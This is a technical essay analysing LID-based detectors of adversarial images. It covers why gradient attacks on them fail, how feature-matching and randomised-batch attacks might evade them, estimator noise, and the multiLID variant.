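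*ML-LOO* reports a similar weakness in a separate comparison of several detectors on Carlini-Wagner attacks at κ = 0, at κ = 50 and at the random mixture of values described earlier. LID and two other established methods failed to detect the mixed-confidence images effectively. The paper proposes a competing detector, so its researchers had no incentive to get the best performance from LID. Still, the boundary account would predict failure on the mixture in particular, because it gives the adversarial images roughly the same spread of confidence as the clean ones.

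### Images made for a different classifier

In a second experiment, Lu and colleagues crafted adversarial images on one classifier and used them to attack another protected by a LID detector. They again trained the detector on the same attack and κ, this time using images made for the protected classifier. They concluded that LID was ineffective against transferred images, and some of the detection rates look very low. On CIFAR-10, for example, the detector flagged 1.01% of Carlini-Wagner images at κ = 0.

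But most of these images weren't adversarial for the protected classifier, which labelled 96.30% of them correctly without the detector. An image that fooled only some other network does no harm here, so letting it through is arguably the right decision.

The defender needs to know the share of successful attacks, meaning images that got past both the classifier and the detector. Lu and colleagues don't list this number, but readers can calculate it by subtracting two shares they do list from 100%, the images the detector flagged and the images it let through that the classifier still got right.

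| Dataset and attack | κ | Flagged (%) | Let through, label correct (%) | Let through, label wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CW | 0 | 1.01 | 95.28 | 3.71 |
| CIFAR-10, CW | 40 | 17.70 | 72.73 | 9.57 |
| CIFAR-10, EAD | 40 | 23.43 | 57.19 | 19.38 |
| MNIST, CW | 0 | 25.90 | 73.48 | 0.62 |
| MNIST, CW | 40 | 36.29 | 2.31 | 61.40 |
| MNIST, EAD | 40 | 31.25 | 0.80 | 67.95 |

On MNIST, transferred high-confidence images beat the whole system more than 60% of the time. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded less than 20% of the time even at κ = 40, mainly because few of the images fooled the second classifier.

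On CIFAR-10 at κ = 40, 15.55% of Carlini-Wagner images fooled the protected classifier and 9.57% did so and also escaped detection, so the detector caught about 38% of the images that fooled the classifier. The corresponding rate for MNIST is about 35%. The CIFAR-10 rate is close to the 40% that Lu and colleagues found when they attacked the protected classifier directly, so transferring the images doesn't seem to have made them much harder to detect at this confidence level. Raising κ here mainly made more of the attacks work.

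### An attack that goes too far

Ma and colleagues reported an AUC of 99.78 on BIM-b images from CIFAR-10, the best result for any of the five attacks. BIM-b's 50 steps probably carry images well beyond the boundary, so this result suggests that being deep inside the wrong class does not hide an image from the detector.

Part of the reason could be that the detector was trained on BIM-b images, since logistic regression can learn to flag unusually low scores as easily as high ones. But a detector trained only on FGM still had an AUC of 91.61 on BIM-b, so BIM-b must have shifted the scores in broadly the same way as FGM.

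A second possibility is that BIM-b pushes images past the region where clean images lie. In the simplified example above, suppose the attacked image continues along the same line until it is 10 units beyond the wrong class's images and 16 from the original class's. The two distances are fairly similar again, so the score goes back up from 1.2 to 4.3. If so, the LID score would be high near the boundary, fall to normal at the depth of a typical clean image, and rise again further out. That would also explain why detection on MNIST recovered at κ = 40.

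*A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* (2019) gives some support to the idea that an attack can overshoot. It argues that natural images tend to be close to a boundary that an attack could push them across, so an image far inside a class is suspicious. When the paper's attacker made images more stable under random noise, the images moved away from the boundary, and pushing them into another class took more steps. This result concerns distance to the boundary, not LID, but it shows that moving an adversarial image deeper into a class doesn't always make it look more natural.

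The size of the change could also affect detection. BIM-b altered the images about nine times as much as the low-confidence Carlini-Wagner attack, and these larger changes may disturb the neighbour distances at early layers regardless of what happens near the output. But FGM was the hardest attack to detect, even though its changes were nearly as large as BIM-b's.

Other groups' results on BIM-b are mixed. *Interpretable BoW Networks for Adversarial Example Detection* (2019) also trained a LID detector on FGSM and tested it on CIFAR-10, where it scored only 68.33 on BIM-b. The same detector scored 89.26 on FGSM, above the 82.38 in Ma and colleagues' paper, so a faulty reimplementation doesn't obviously explain the low BIM-b score. The 2021 review, however, found that LID did relatively well on BIM and on L-infinity PGD.

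The review also gives a counterexample close to the decision boundary. HopSkipJump is an attack that uses only the classifier's outputs and searches along the boundary. According to the boundary account, its images should therefore be at similar distances from two classes and have high LID scores, but LID detected them effectively only on CIFAR-10. The reviewers think it failed elsewhere because the distance distribution is hard to estimate near the boundary. This is almost the reverse of the boundary account, and neither explanation is supported by measurements of the neighbours.

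Confidence explains part of the detector's weakness, since raising κ alone cut detection of Carlini-Wagner images on CIFAR-10 by more than half. It doesn't explain why the detector caught BIM-b, why it missed EAD at κ = 0, or why it did so much worse in tests by Athalye and colleagues than in those by Lu and colleagues. A better predictor may be how closely an attacked image's neighbour distances match those of clean images at the layers the detector uses. Raising κ can bring these distances closer to the clean ones, but raising it too far may overshoot them, and the best setting probably depends on the norm and the network.

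## Gradients that exist but mislead the attacker

The adaptive attack of 2018 tried to lower the LID score by following its gradient, and it almost always failed. Athalye and colleagues traced the failure to the gradient. They call the search for the k nearest neighbours non-differentiable, but a few paragraphs later they say that the LID computation is differentiable. Both statements are correct because they apply to different parts of the score. An image in the reference batch is either among the k nearest or not, so the search is not differentiable. Once the neighbours are fixed, the score depends smoothly on their distances.

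### The gradient of the score

Take one layer of the network. Let h be the attacked image's activations there, n_i the activations of its i-th nearest neighbour, and r_i the distance between the two. The LID score is −1/A, where A is the average of log(r_i / r_k). The gradient of log r_i with respect to h is (h − n_i)/r_i², and the derivative of −1/A is 1/A² times the derivative of A. Since 1/A² is the square of the score,

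∇LID = LID² · (1/k) Σ [ (h − n_i)/r_i² − (h − n_k)/r_k² ]

with the sum running from i = 1 to k.

An attacker who wants a lower score moves h against this gradient, which pulls h towards each nearer neighbour with strength 1/r_i and pushes it away from the farthest one. The score falls because the distances become less alike.

The formula switches only when a different image becomes the k-th neighbour. If two nearer neighbours trade places, the sum has the same terms in a different order. An image from outside the set can enter only by taking the k-th place, and at that moment it is exactly as far away as the image it replaces. So the score itself doesn't jump, but its gradient does. (The formula also breaks down if h lands exactly on a neighbour or if all k distances are equal, but an attack is unlikely to hit either case exactly.)

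Kinks like these don't normally stop an attacker. Many image classifiers use the ReLU activation function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and so has a kink at zero, yet gradient-based attacks defeat these classifiers easily. The LID score must therefore have some other problem.

### Why descending it fails

The farthest neighbour has an outsized effect on the gradient because its term appears in the sum once for each of the other neighbours, or 19 times when k = 20. Suppose the neighbours are all at nearly the same distance, as they are when the score is high, and are scattered in unrelated directions around a common centre. The pulls from the 19 nearer neighbours then largely cancel. Their combined pull is only about √19, or 4.4, times that of a single neighbour, while the push from the farthest is 19 times as strong as a single pull. A step down the gradient therefore mostly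 moves the input away from the farthest neighbour.

As the attacker moves the input away from its k-th nearest neighbour, another image soon takes that place. If the data grow with distance as the estimator assumes, the next image out is farther away by only about 1/(k × LID) of the distance, which for k = 20 is 1.7% when the score is 3 and 0.17% when it is 30. Continuing in the same direction then does little to lower the score, because it barely increases the distance to the new neighbour. Under the same assumptions, the new gradient is almost at right angles to the old one. The gradient is therefore least reliable where the score is highest, which is where the attacker most needs it.

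Athalye and colleagues note that the gradient concerns the distances to the current neighbours and doesn't represent the direction towards the best set of neighbours. With a batch of 100 and k = 20, the other 80 images don't appear in the formula. A cluster of them just outside the current set could give the attacked image an ordinary score, and the gradient would not reflect it.

In the simplified case from the previous section, an image deep inside either class has a low score. As the image moves along the straight line between the two positions, the distances become more alike and the score rises, becoming infinite at the midpoint, where they are equal. So from the start, following the gradient to lower the score moves the image back towards its own class. An attack that weights the score heavily will tend to stay in that class, while one that weights it lightly may cross into the other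 class and stop while the score is still high.

Athalye and colleagues observed these two outcomes when they penalised a high LID score, as the resulting images were either not adversarial or still detected. They don't report how often the neighbours changed during the attack, so the finer mechanism above is a deduction from the formula. Real activations also have many dimensions, and there may well be a path around the region of high LID scores.

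The gradient is still useful in some cases. When Hasanebrahimi and colleagues attacked CLIP, adding a penalty on the score was enough to push the detector well below chance on one dataset, though it had much less effect on the other.

### What the failed test measured

Ma and colleagues penalised the size of the change but set no limit on it. The constant α, which multiplied the other terms, could go as high as a million, while the squared L2 distance between any two CIFAR-10 images is at most 3,072. The attack could therefore, in effect, have replaced the image with a clean photograph of something else, which the classifier would label differently and the detector would accept as readily as any other clean image. Such a solution exists for practically every starting image, so a lack of solutions can't explain the attack's near-total failure. Athalye and colleagues likewise conclude that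 an unbounded attack with less than 100% success has got stuck in a local minimum, a point from which every small step increases the loss.

The test can't show whether an evading image exists within a small perturbation budget. It relies only on the certainty that some evading image exists, and that image could be a photograph of something else, which isn't an adversarial example in any useful sense. The oblivious high-confidence attack did find evading images within a small budget, about half the usual one.

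The test of the full detector had a second fault, unrelated to gradients. The detector used scores from every layer, but the attack penalised the score only at the pre-softmax layer. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, call a loss function consistent if higher values always mean a stronger attack. With an inconsistent loss, even a perfect optimiser may fail to evade the defence. Ma and colleagues' loss was inconsistent because an image could have an ideal score at the pre-softmax layer and still be detected from its scores at other layers. The full detector's perfect record is therefore only slightly stronger evidence of robustness than the single-layer detector's near-perfect record.

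The same kind of attack had beaten kernel density, but that may be because kernel density is easier to lower by gradient descent. It has no cut-off at the k-th neighbour, so its gradient changes gradually as the image moves. If this explains the different results, they show little about which score is harder to evade.

### Obfuscated gradients

Researchers say that a defence masks its gradients if it "does not have useful gradients" for finding adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues use the term obfuscated gradients for a special case of this, in which the design of the defence necessarily has that effect. They distinguish three kinds:

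- **Shattered gradients** don't exist or are incorrect, because of a non-differentiable step or numerical instability.
- **Stochastic gradients** depend on randomness at test time, so a single sample gives a poor estimate.
- **Vanishing or exploding gradients** come from very deep computations, such as running a network many times in a loop.

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" classifies LID as a case of shattered gradients. The paper's definition includes defences that use only differentiable operations but whose gradients don't lead an attacker to the best result overall, which describes the LID score well. Seven of the nine ICLR 2018 defences it studied, including LID, relied on obfuscated gradients.

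They also list five warning signs, including the failure of an unbounded attack. Another is that a black-box attack, which has no access to the gradient, does better than a white-box attack, which has full access, even though extra knowledge shouldn't hurt a competent attacker. The LID detector showed something similar: attackers who ignored the detector got about 95% of their images past it, while attackers who knew all about it got almost none past. The comparison is loose, because the two groups used different norms and didn't always face the same trained detector, but it's hard to see how that could explain so large a gap in the wrong direction.

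A third sign is a one-step attack beating an iterative one. FGM was much harder to detect than BIM-b, but neither attack followed the gradient of the LID score, so their ranking isn't evidence about that gradient. The classifier's own gradients worked fine, since the iterative attacks did better against the classifier alone, with FGM leaving 3.15% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and both versions of BIM leaving none. Ma and colleagues don't report the experiments that would reveal the remaining signs, which are that random sampling succeeds where gradients fail and that a bigger budget doesn't bring more success.

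An attacker can sometimes find a trend that a misleading gradient hides. Tramèr and colleagues studied k-Winners-Take-All, a defence that keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero. Tiny changes to the image alter which activations are kept, so the gradient is valid only in an extremely small region. The designers reported 13.1% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 with standard training, and 50.0% when they also trained the network on adversarial examples. Tramèr and colleagues reduced these figures to 0% and 0.16% by averaging the gradient over many nearby points. The analogy with LID is imperfect because this defence's output jumps, whereas the LID score only has kinks. If anything, that should make the LID score easier to smooth.

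Sitawarin and Wagner (2019) provide closer evidence in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, where they attacked a defence that also searches for neighbours. The defence, a classifier by Papernot and McDaniel, finds an image's nearest training images at every layer and lets them vote on the label. Each training image either gets a vote or doesn't, so the gradient of the vote is zero wherever it exists, which is worse for an attacker than the LID score's misleading gradient. Sitawarin and Wagner replaced the sharp cut-off with a gradual one and steered the attacked image towards training images they had picked beforehand from a wrong class.

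This attack cut accuracy on MNIST from 98.83% to 17.44% when each pixel could change by up to 0.2. The adaptive attack that Papernot and McDaniel had used to test their own defence left accuracy at 88.91%. Like LID's designers, they had seen their own attack mostly fail and taken that as a good sign.

### Matching a natural image

An attacker may not need the gradient of the score at all. The argument for this has three premises.

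1. For a given reference batch, any statistic computed from neighbour distances at a layer depends on the attacked image only through its activations at that layer.
2. If those activations equal the activations of a natural image, the statistic is therefore the same as that image's.
3. Within the perturbation budget, an attacker can bring the activations close enough to natural ones at every layer the detector uses.

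If all three hold, the attacker can move the input's activations towards those of a natural image, which brings the LID score towards that image's score without optimising it directly. The distance between the two sets of activations is smooth, and computing it doesn't require choosing neighbours. The same argument applies to kernel density, neighbour votes and any other function of the same distances.

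The first premise is true by construction and the second follows from it, so the argument depends on the third, which is false if taken strictly. Ma and colleagues' detector counts the input as a layer, where the activations are the pixels, so an image that matched a natural photograph at that layer would be the same photograph. The layers just after the input probably allow little more difference between the two images. *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* (2015) cites work showing that early layers are largely invertible, so most of the image can be recovered from their activations. It adds that adversarial noise may be an exception, because it is very unlikely to occur in natural images.

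But the attacker doesn't have to match the same natural image at every layer, as long as each layer's score looks ordinary. In the early layers, a slightly altered image is still close to its clean original, so its neighbour distances, and therefore its score, barely change. In the late layers, it can match an image of the wrong class. The middle layers are difficult because the activations there may not closely resemble those of either image.

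### How close the matches get

Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, measured how closely an attacker can match one image's activations to another's. They altered a source image to bring its activations at one chosen layer as close as possible to those of an unrelated guide image. Most of their tests used Caffenet, a network trained on the large photograph collection ImageNet. The table gives the remaining distance between the altered image's activations and the guide's, as a fraction of the original distance between the source's and the guide's.

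| Largest change per pixel (out of 255) | Conv2, an early layer | FC7, a late layer |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.79 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.66 | 0.12 |
| 15 | 0.57 | 0.07 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| 25 | 0.45 | 0.05 |

The five spread-out neighbours from the first section, which give a LID score of 2.8, can show how these fractions would affect the score. If the neighbours surround the guide, the source started 2.5 units away, and the remaining gap points straight off the surface on which the neighbours lie, then the FC7 match at a change of 10 raises the score only to 2.9, while the Conv2 match raises it to 6.0. A late-layer match would therefore pass easily, but an attempt to match the guide at an early layer would produce the sort of image that the detector is designed to catch, so the attacker would do better to leave the early layers alone.

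Sabour and colleagues examined nearest neighbours but didn't compute LID. At FC7 in Caffenet, 71% of the altered images had exactly the same three nearest neighbours as their guides, and 95% shared at least two. In the other five networks, the share with all three in common ranged from 72% to 91%. They also tested whether the altered images were outliers among the natural images around the guide, using a local model of the manifold and a comparison of directions to nearby points. The altered images looked much like the natural ones, whereas images from an ordinary misclassification attack fitted the local model poorly. This agrees with Ma and colleagues' finding that ordinary attacks leave unusual neighbour distances, and it suggests that those distances come from what the attacks optimise.

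Two things weaken this as evidence about the 2018 detector. Sabour and colleagues targeted one layer at a time, so they didn't show that an image can look natural at all layers together. Their method also often worked poorly on small images like those in the LID experiments. It succeeded on some MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, but for others they had to allow changes so large that traces of the guide became visible. Caffenet's input has about 50 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 classifier's, so an attacker has far more values to adjust.

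A better test exists for CIFAR-10, though it covers only the final layer. *The Odds are Odd* proposed a detector that adds random noise to an image and checks how much the logits change, and claimed a 71.4% detection rate at the standard perturbation limit of 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues attacked it by altering each image so that its logits matched those of a natural image from another class. This fooled the classifier every time, and the detector caught only 17% of the images in one version and 10% in another. When they also made the logits match under added noise, the detection rate fell to zero.

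They explain that most existing attacks produce images either abnormally close to the decision boundary or with abnormally high confidence. Matching a natural image's logits avoids both extremes. It also sets the right level of confidence, so the attacker doesn't have to find a good value of κ by trial and error.

Sitawarin and Wagner compared their attack with a weaker one from Papernot and McDaniel, which matched a guide image at the first layer and relied on the match carrying through to the rest. Sitawarin and Wagner call this requirement excessively strict. Their own attack needed only a large share of neighbours from the wrong class, and it did far better. Their example shows the two-part pattern described above, since the altered digit's first-layer neighbours generally still belonged to the original class, while almost every neighbour at the final layer belonged to the wrong one.

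The adversarial images in these attacks still did not have quite the same kind of neighbours as natural images. Papernot and McDaniel's defence also gives each image a credibility score, based on how well its neighbours agree. A threshold of 0.1 would have caught 72% of the adversarial images with changes of up to 0.2, and 57% of those with changes of up to 0.3, but it would also have cut accuracy on clean images to 91.15%. Sitawarin and Wagner point out that they did not try to raise credibility in their attacks, so these figures probably overstate how well the defence works.

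The middle layers may matter less for the 2018 detector than they seem to, because its clearest signal came from the layers near the output, where matching works best. But Ma and colleagues measured this on the Carlini-Wagner attack, and a matching attack might need larger changes and so disturb the earlier layers more. Settling the third premise would require recording LID scores at every layer while matching a natural image, which none of these experiments did.

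The premise seems least secure when the classifier is robust. Tramèr and colleagues note that after adversarial training (training on adversarial examples with their correct labels) it is hard to alter an image so that its logits match those of another class, and they expect their matching attack to fail there. *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor* (2019) explains that a robust network responds little to small changes in its input, so it can't change its output abruptly. The same property tends to lower its accuracy on clean images. Ma and colleagues trained their classifiers in the ordinary way, so this exception doesn't help the detector as they tested it.

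## The random reference batch and what the score ignores

An attacker who matches a natural image's activations gets that image's LID score for any reference batch. In practice, the attacker doesn't know which 100 images the detector will draw, and the same image's score changes from one random batch to the next. This variation also affects the defender, whose detection threshold has to allow for it.

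### How much the score varies between batches

The variance of the estimate is about LID²/k, which gives the 22% relative error at k = 20. That is an error of about 0.7 for an image whose true LID is 3 and about 7 for one whose true LID is 30. Lorenz, Keuper and Keuper (2022), in *Unfolding Local Growth Rate Estimates for (Almost) Perfect Adversarial Detection*, warn that the estimates can become arbitrarily poor when the LID is high and the sample is small.

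The 22% figure is an approximation for large k. For a closely related estimator, *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Earth Representations* (2025) gives a variance of about LID²/(k − 3), which makes the error 24% at k = 20. On ideal data, the detector's formula also overestimates LID by about 11% on average, but this matters little for detection because it raises clean and adversarial scores alike.

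To see how much the spread weakens a detector, suppose that it uses one layer, that every clean image has the same true LID, and that the threshold allows 2% false positives. The table shows how many attacked images the detector would catch. These are calculations for data that fit the LID model exactly, not experimental results.

| Attacked image's LID, relative to a clean one | Detection rate, k = 20 | Detection rate, k = 200 |
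|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 4% | 23% |
| 1.25 times | 11% | 85% |
| 1.5 times | 32% | over 99% |
| 2 times | 79% | over 99% |
| 3 times | over 99% | over 99% |

With 20 neighbours, an attacker doesn't need to bring the LID back to normal, because an image whose LID is still 25% too high gets through 89% of the time. Real clean images also differ from one another in LID, which widens the spread further. Lorenz and colleagues found that the scores in one network had a long tail and more than one peak.

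### How far the neighbours reach

LID is a limit at zero distance, so an estimate of it should use only close neighbours. Ma and colleagues write that k should be small enough to keep the sample local, and that the batch must be large enough for the nearest neighbours to stay in the image's vicinity. Their published settings don't seem to meet either condition.

With only about ten CIFAR-10 images of each class in a batch, about half of the 20 nearest neighbours must come from other classes, even if every image of the attacked image's own class is closer than all the rest. The number per class varies from batch to batch, with a standard deviation of three, but a given class will supply 20 or more images in only about one batch in 500. (This sets aside whether the batch contains the attacked image's own original.)

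Ma and colleagues had roughly 6,800 clean CIFAR-10 images for training the detector. The nearest 20 images in a batch of 100 extend about as far as the nearest 1,350 in that full set.

Péter, Bailey and colleagues (2026) analysed this effect of small samples in *On the Use of Bagging for Local Intrinsic Dimensionality Estimation*. Two of them, James Bailey and Michael Houle, also worked on the 2018 detector. They took random subsamples from synthetic datasets of 2,500 points with known dimension, estimated LID in each subsample, and averaged the results. In a small subsample, a point's k nearest neighbours are farther away, so they can lie on surfaces of different dimension. On most of the datasets, the average was less accurate than a single estimate from all the data when k was large and the sampling rate was low.

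For averaged estimates, they recommend a k of about 5 to 10, with subsamples still large enough to represent the classes in the data. They didn't test any detectors. They also note that some applications need only to rank points by LID and can tolerate a large bias. A detector is arguably one of these, since it only needs adversarial images to score higher than clean ones. So poor locality doesn't by itself make the detector fail, but it undermines the explanation of why it works.

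### What the score measures instead

Suppose that the batch grows and k stays at a fifth of its size. The noise then disappears, but the score does not approach LID. If F(r) is again the probability that a random image lies within distance r, and R is the radius that contains a fifth of all images, the score approaches

( ∫ F(r)/F(R) · dr/r )⁻¹

with the integral running from 0 to R. Every distance up to R contributes. The result is low when some of the nearest fifth are much closer than the rest, and high when they are all about equally far away. It equals LID if F grows as the same power of r over the whole range, which is unlikely when the range spans several classes.

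The score measures the contrast between near and far images within the nearest fifth of the data. In the earlier simplified case, a clean image with ten neighbours at distance 1 and ten at distance 5 scored 1.2. The same image would score 1.8 if the batch happened to contain only seven images of its class, and 1.0 if it contained thirteen.

The softmax layer is an example of how this contrast can separate adversarial images from clean ones without involving dimension. Its activations are the ten class probabilities. In this example, we assume the classifier is nearly certain about every image in the batch.

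- A clean image has ten neighbours of its own class at a distance of, say, 0.01 and ten others at about 1.41. It scores 0.4.
- An adversarial image that splits the probability evenly between two classes is about 0.71 from the images of both. If ten are at 0.70 and ten at 0.72, it scores 71.
- An adversarial image that the classifier assigns to the wrong class with near certainty has the same distances as the clean image, so it also scores 0.4.

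At this layer, then, the score mostly reflects whether the classifier assigns similar probabilities to its top classes. This fits the finding by Ma and colleagues that the softmax layer gave the clearest separation for images made with the Carlini-Wagner attack, which by default stops as soon as the wrong class leads.

If the contrast between classes matters this much, the detector should do worse when the batch has few images per class. We can roughly check this with results from Lorenz and colleagues, who ran the original LID method with batches of 100 and k = 20 on three datasets with very different numbers of classes. The table shows AUC in per cent for their wide residual networks, a common type of image classifier.

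| Dataset | Classes | Expected images of a given class per batch | PGD | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 10 | 99.1 | 94.7 | 91.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 1 | 98.0 | 60.7 | 56.3 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 0.1 | 100.0 | 60.3 | 62.0 |

Detection of PGD barely changes, but detection of the two minimal-perturbation attacks falls from over 90 to about 60. A second network, VGG-16, shows a similar drop between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. One explanation is that minimal-perturbation attacks leave little trace except that the image lies between two classes, and neighbour distances can reveal this only if the batch contains several images of each class. PGD may disturb the activations enough that its images stand out from those of any class.

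The comparison isn't controlled, since the classifiers and images differ as well as the number of classes. The CIFAR-10 result for Carlini-Wagner also varied between repeats, with a standard deviation of about eight points. Still, about 90% of random ImageNet batches contain no image from a given class, so near-perfect detection of PGD on ImageNet can't depend on how far an image has moved from other members of its own class.

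Ma and colleagues tried a batch of 1,000 on ordinary Carlini-Wagner images from all three of their datasets. They varied k from 10% to 90% of the batch and found a higher peak AUC than with a batch of 100. The improvement seems to come from lower noise. At each percentage there were ten times as many neighbours, which cuts the standard error by about two-thirds, but the neighbourhood was just as wide. Even the smallest k, 100, was about the number of images the batch would contain from any one CIFAR-10 class.

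Keeping k at 20 in the larger batch would have been more informative about locality. The noise would have stayed the same while the neighbours would have been much closer, and on CIFAR-10 nearly all of them could have come from one class. Ma and colleagues don't report that combination, and they left the trade-off between batch size, estimation accuracy and detection to future work.

### Distance drops out of the score

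The score depends only on the ratios r_i/r_k, so multiplying every distance by ten doesn't change it. The five spread-out neighbours from the first section, at distances from 1.0 to 2.0, gave a score of 2.8, and neighbours at distances from 10 to 20 in the same proportions give 2.8 too. Two points can therefore have equal LID and very different densities, which is the reverse of the 2018 paper's example of two points with equal density and different LID.

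This property, scale invariance, is useful in practice because activations differ greatly in size between layers and networks, and a measure that depends on absolute distance needs adjusting for each. When Ma and colleagues tuned kernel density, the best bandwidth (the distance within which a neighbour counts heavily) was 3.79 on MNIST, 0.26 on CIFAR-10 and 1.0 on SVHN. The best k for LID was 20 or 30 on all three, and the LID detector's AUC was less sensitive to k than kernel density's was to bandwidth.

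The disadvantage is that an image can be unusually far from all clean images and still have an ordinary score. This distance is limited because the reference images stay fixed when the attacker changes the image. The distances from an image to two of its neighbours can't differ by more than the distance between those neighbours, so they become more alike as the image moves far away, and the score rises. If an image has a score of 2.8, the distance to its farthest neighbour is at most about 3.3 times the greatest distance between any two of its neighbours. For a clean image surrounded by its neighbours, the farthest one is usually closer than that greatest distance. An attacker therefore gains limited room to move an image away from the data, perhaps to a few times the normal distance.

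A defender could close this gap by adding a score that depends on the distances themselves, such as kernel density. The attacker would then have to match the distances as well as their ratios, which an attack can do by matching a natural image's activations closely enough.

### Whether an unknown batch protects the detector

Other designers have used randomness as a defence, though Ma and colleagues don't present their random batch as one. A 2018 defence randomly transformed images before classifying them, and its designers thought the attacker's ignorance of the random choices was "particularly crucial in developing strong defenses". Athalye and colleagues broke it completely without knowing the choices in advance.

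With Expectation over Transformation, the attacker needs only the distribution from which the defence draws its random choices. At each step, the attacker makes several random draws, computes the gradient for each, and follows the average. Averaging the gradients gives the gradient of the average result, so the attack improves the image's expected result over all possible draws.

It worked on two more randomised defences. The first switched off random activations, and ten draws per step were enough to reduce its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% at ε = 0.031. The second randomly resized and padded each image. Its designers' strongest attack had left it with 32.8% accuracy, and they had called an attack over more random choices "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues reduced the accuracy to 0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the classifier in all ten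 of ten trials. The designers' attack had failed because it was tuned to a small fixed set of random patterns and didn't carry over to new ones.

The same approach should apply to LID. An attacker can draw batches from any similar collection of photographs and average the score over them. With 25 batches, the standard error falls from 22% to about 4.5%. Averaging may even make the gradient more useful than that of a single known batch. An image just outside the 20 nearest in one batch will be among them in another, so more images contribute to the gradient and it changes less abruptly. Averaging wouldn't remove the region of high scores between two classes, though, and the attack could still get stuck there.

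Nobody seems to have tried this on the 2018 detector. The closest test is Hasanebrahimi and colleagues' attack on CLIP, which succeeded on one of two datasets without using the detector's own batch.

Two other kinds of attack avoid the problem. An attack that matches a natural image's activations works whichever batch the detector draws, and an oblivious attack doesn't use the score.

Randomness could also help an attacker who can try more than once. In the idealised table above, a detector with k = 20 catches 79% of images whose LID is double the normal value. If the detector draws a new batch for every query, an attacker who submits the same image ten times has about a 90% chance of getting it through at least once. Using one fixed batch prevents this, but it also removes any protection the randomness gave.

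### Whether more layers average out the noise

Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the estimator is unstable on such small samples, but argue that the learning process more than compensates. They cite the detector's high AUC despite the noise. This is a fair reply for the attacks they tested, because an error of 22% in each score does little harm when adversarial images score far higher than clean ones.

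How much the extra layers help depends on whether their errors are independent. Péter and colleagues show that averaging B equally noisy estimates multiplies the variance by

ρ + (1 − ρ)/B

where ρ is the correlation between any two of them. They derived this for estimates from different subsamples, but the same algebra applies to scores from different layers. With 26 layers and no correlation, the error would fall from 22% to 4.4%. With a correlation of 0.5 it would fall only to 16%, and with 0.9 to 21%.

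The detector uses the same batch at every layer, so the correlation between the layers' errors may well be high. A batch with unusually many dogs, for example, would probably lower a dog's score at several late layers at once. Unlike a plain average, logistic regression can give two layers weights of opposite sign, which would cancel some of the error they share. Ma and colleagues don't report the correlations, so it isn't clear how much noise remains after training.

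Averaging over several batches is a more reliable option for a defender. Two random batches of 100 from 6,800 images barely overlap, so their errors are almost independent, and ten batches would cut the standard error to about 7%. This takes ten times as many distance calculations, but the attacked image goes through the network only once.

Less noise helps only if the attacked images still have unusual scores on average. In the oblivious attack by Athalye and colleagues, the detector flagged 3% of attacked images and 2% of clean ones. In the idealised one-layer case, those rates correspond to an LID 5% above normal. Using 200 neighbours instead of 20 would, in that case, raise the detection rate to 8%.

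It is less clear whether a larger batch would help with the high-confidence images that Lu and colleagues tested, where the AUC on CIFAR-10 stayed near 83%. A larger batch with ten times as many neighbours could push the AUC above 99% if sampling noise were the only reason that the clean and adversarial scores overlapped, but it would barely help if the overlap came from real differences between images. Lu and colleagues kept the batch at 100 throughout, and Ma and colleagues tried the larger one only on ordinary Carlini-Wagner images.

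## Keeping the neighbour distances separate: multiLID

Lorenz and colleagues released multiLID as a preprint in 2022 and published it at VISAPP, a computer-vision conference, in 2023. The 2018 detector averages each layer's distance ratios into a single LID score, while multiLID passes on each ratio separately. It keeps the batch of 100 images and the 20 neighbours, along with the noise they introduce.

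### From one score to a profile

With the distances r_1 to r_k defined as before, the neighbour-distance profile at one layer is the list of numbers

p_i = −log(r_i / r_k), for i = 1 to k

An entry is large when that neighbour is much closer than the farthest one, and the last entry is always zero. The LID score is one over the average of the entries:

LID = k / (p_1 + p_2 + … + p_k)

The profile therefore determines the score, but many different profiles give the same score. The two sets of four neighbours below are an example.

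| Neighbour | Doubling: distance | Profile entry | One close: distance | Profile entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.08 | 0.125 | 4.16 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.39 | 8 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.69 | 8 | 0 |
| 4 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Average entry | | 1.04 | | 1.04 |
| LID score | | 0.96 | | 0.96 |

The 2018 detector can't distinguish between these two sets of neighbours. In the first, each neighbour is twice as far away as the one before. In the second, one neighbour almost coincides with the image and the other three are equally far away.

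The profile is multi-scale in that it records how the number of neighbours grows from one rank to the next. If we replace volume with a count of neighbours in the two-radius formula, the dimension between ranks i and j is ln(j/i) / (p_i − p_j). For the doubling distances, the dimension is 1 between the first and second neighbours and 0.5 between the second and fourth. For the other set, the corresponding values are 0.17 and infinity.

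The scales are neighbour ranks rather than fixed radii, so the detector compares two images' fifth entries even if one image's fifth neighbour is at distance 2 and the other's is at distance 20. Like the LID score, the profile ignores absolute distance and can't distinguish an attacked image from a clean one with exactly the same neighbour distances.

### What separating the distances could add

Lorenz and colleagues argue that the sum in the LID formula mixes growth close to the image with growth much farther out, and so loses information that could distinguish adversarial images from clean ones. This is plausible when the 20 nearest images make up a fifth of the batch.

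On ideal data, however, keeping the distances separate would add no information about the dimension. If the probability of finding another data point within distance r is exactly proportional to r to the power m, where m is the dimension, then the profile entries (apart from the last, and ignoring their order) are independent draws from an exponential distribution with mean 1/m. Their joint likelihood depends on m only through their sum, so the sum contains all the information about m in one layer's profile. Changing m stretches or shrinks the profile without altering its expected shape.

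If the profile works much better than the score, the improvement must come from something other than a difference in dimension at each layer. The neighbours may fall into clusters, as they would with several classes in the batch, or the errors at different layers may be related in ways that separate entries help to cancel. Either way, better detection from the profile does not further support the 2018 theory that adversarial images lie in regions of higher dimension.

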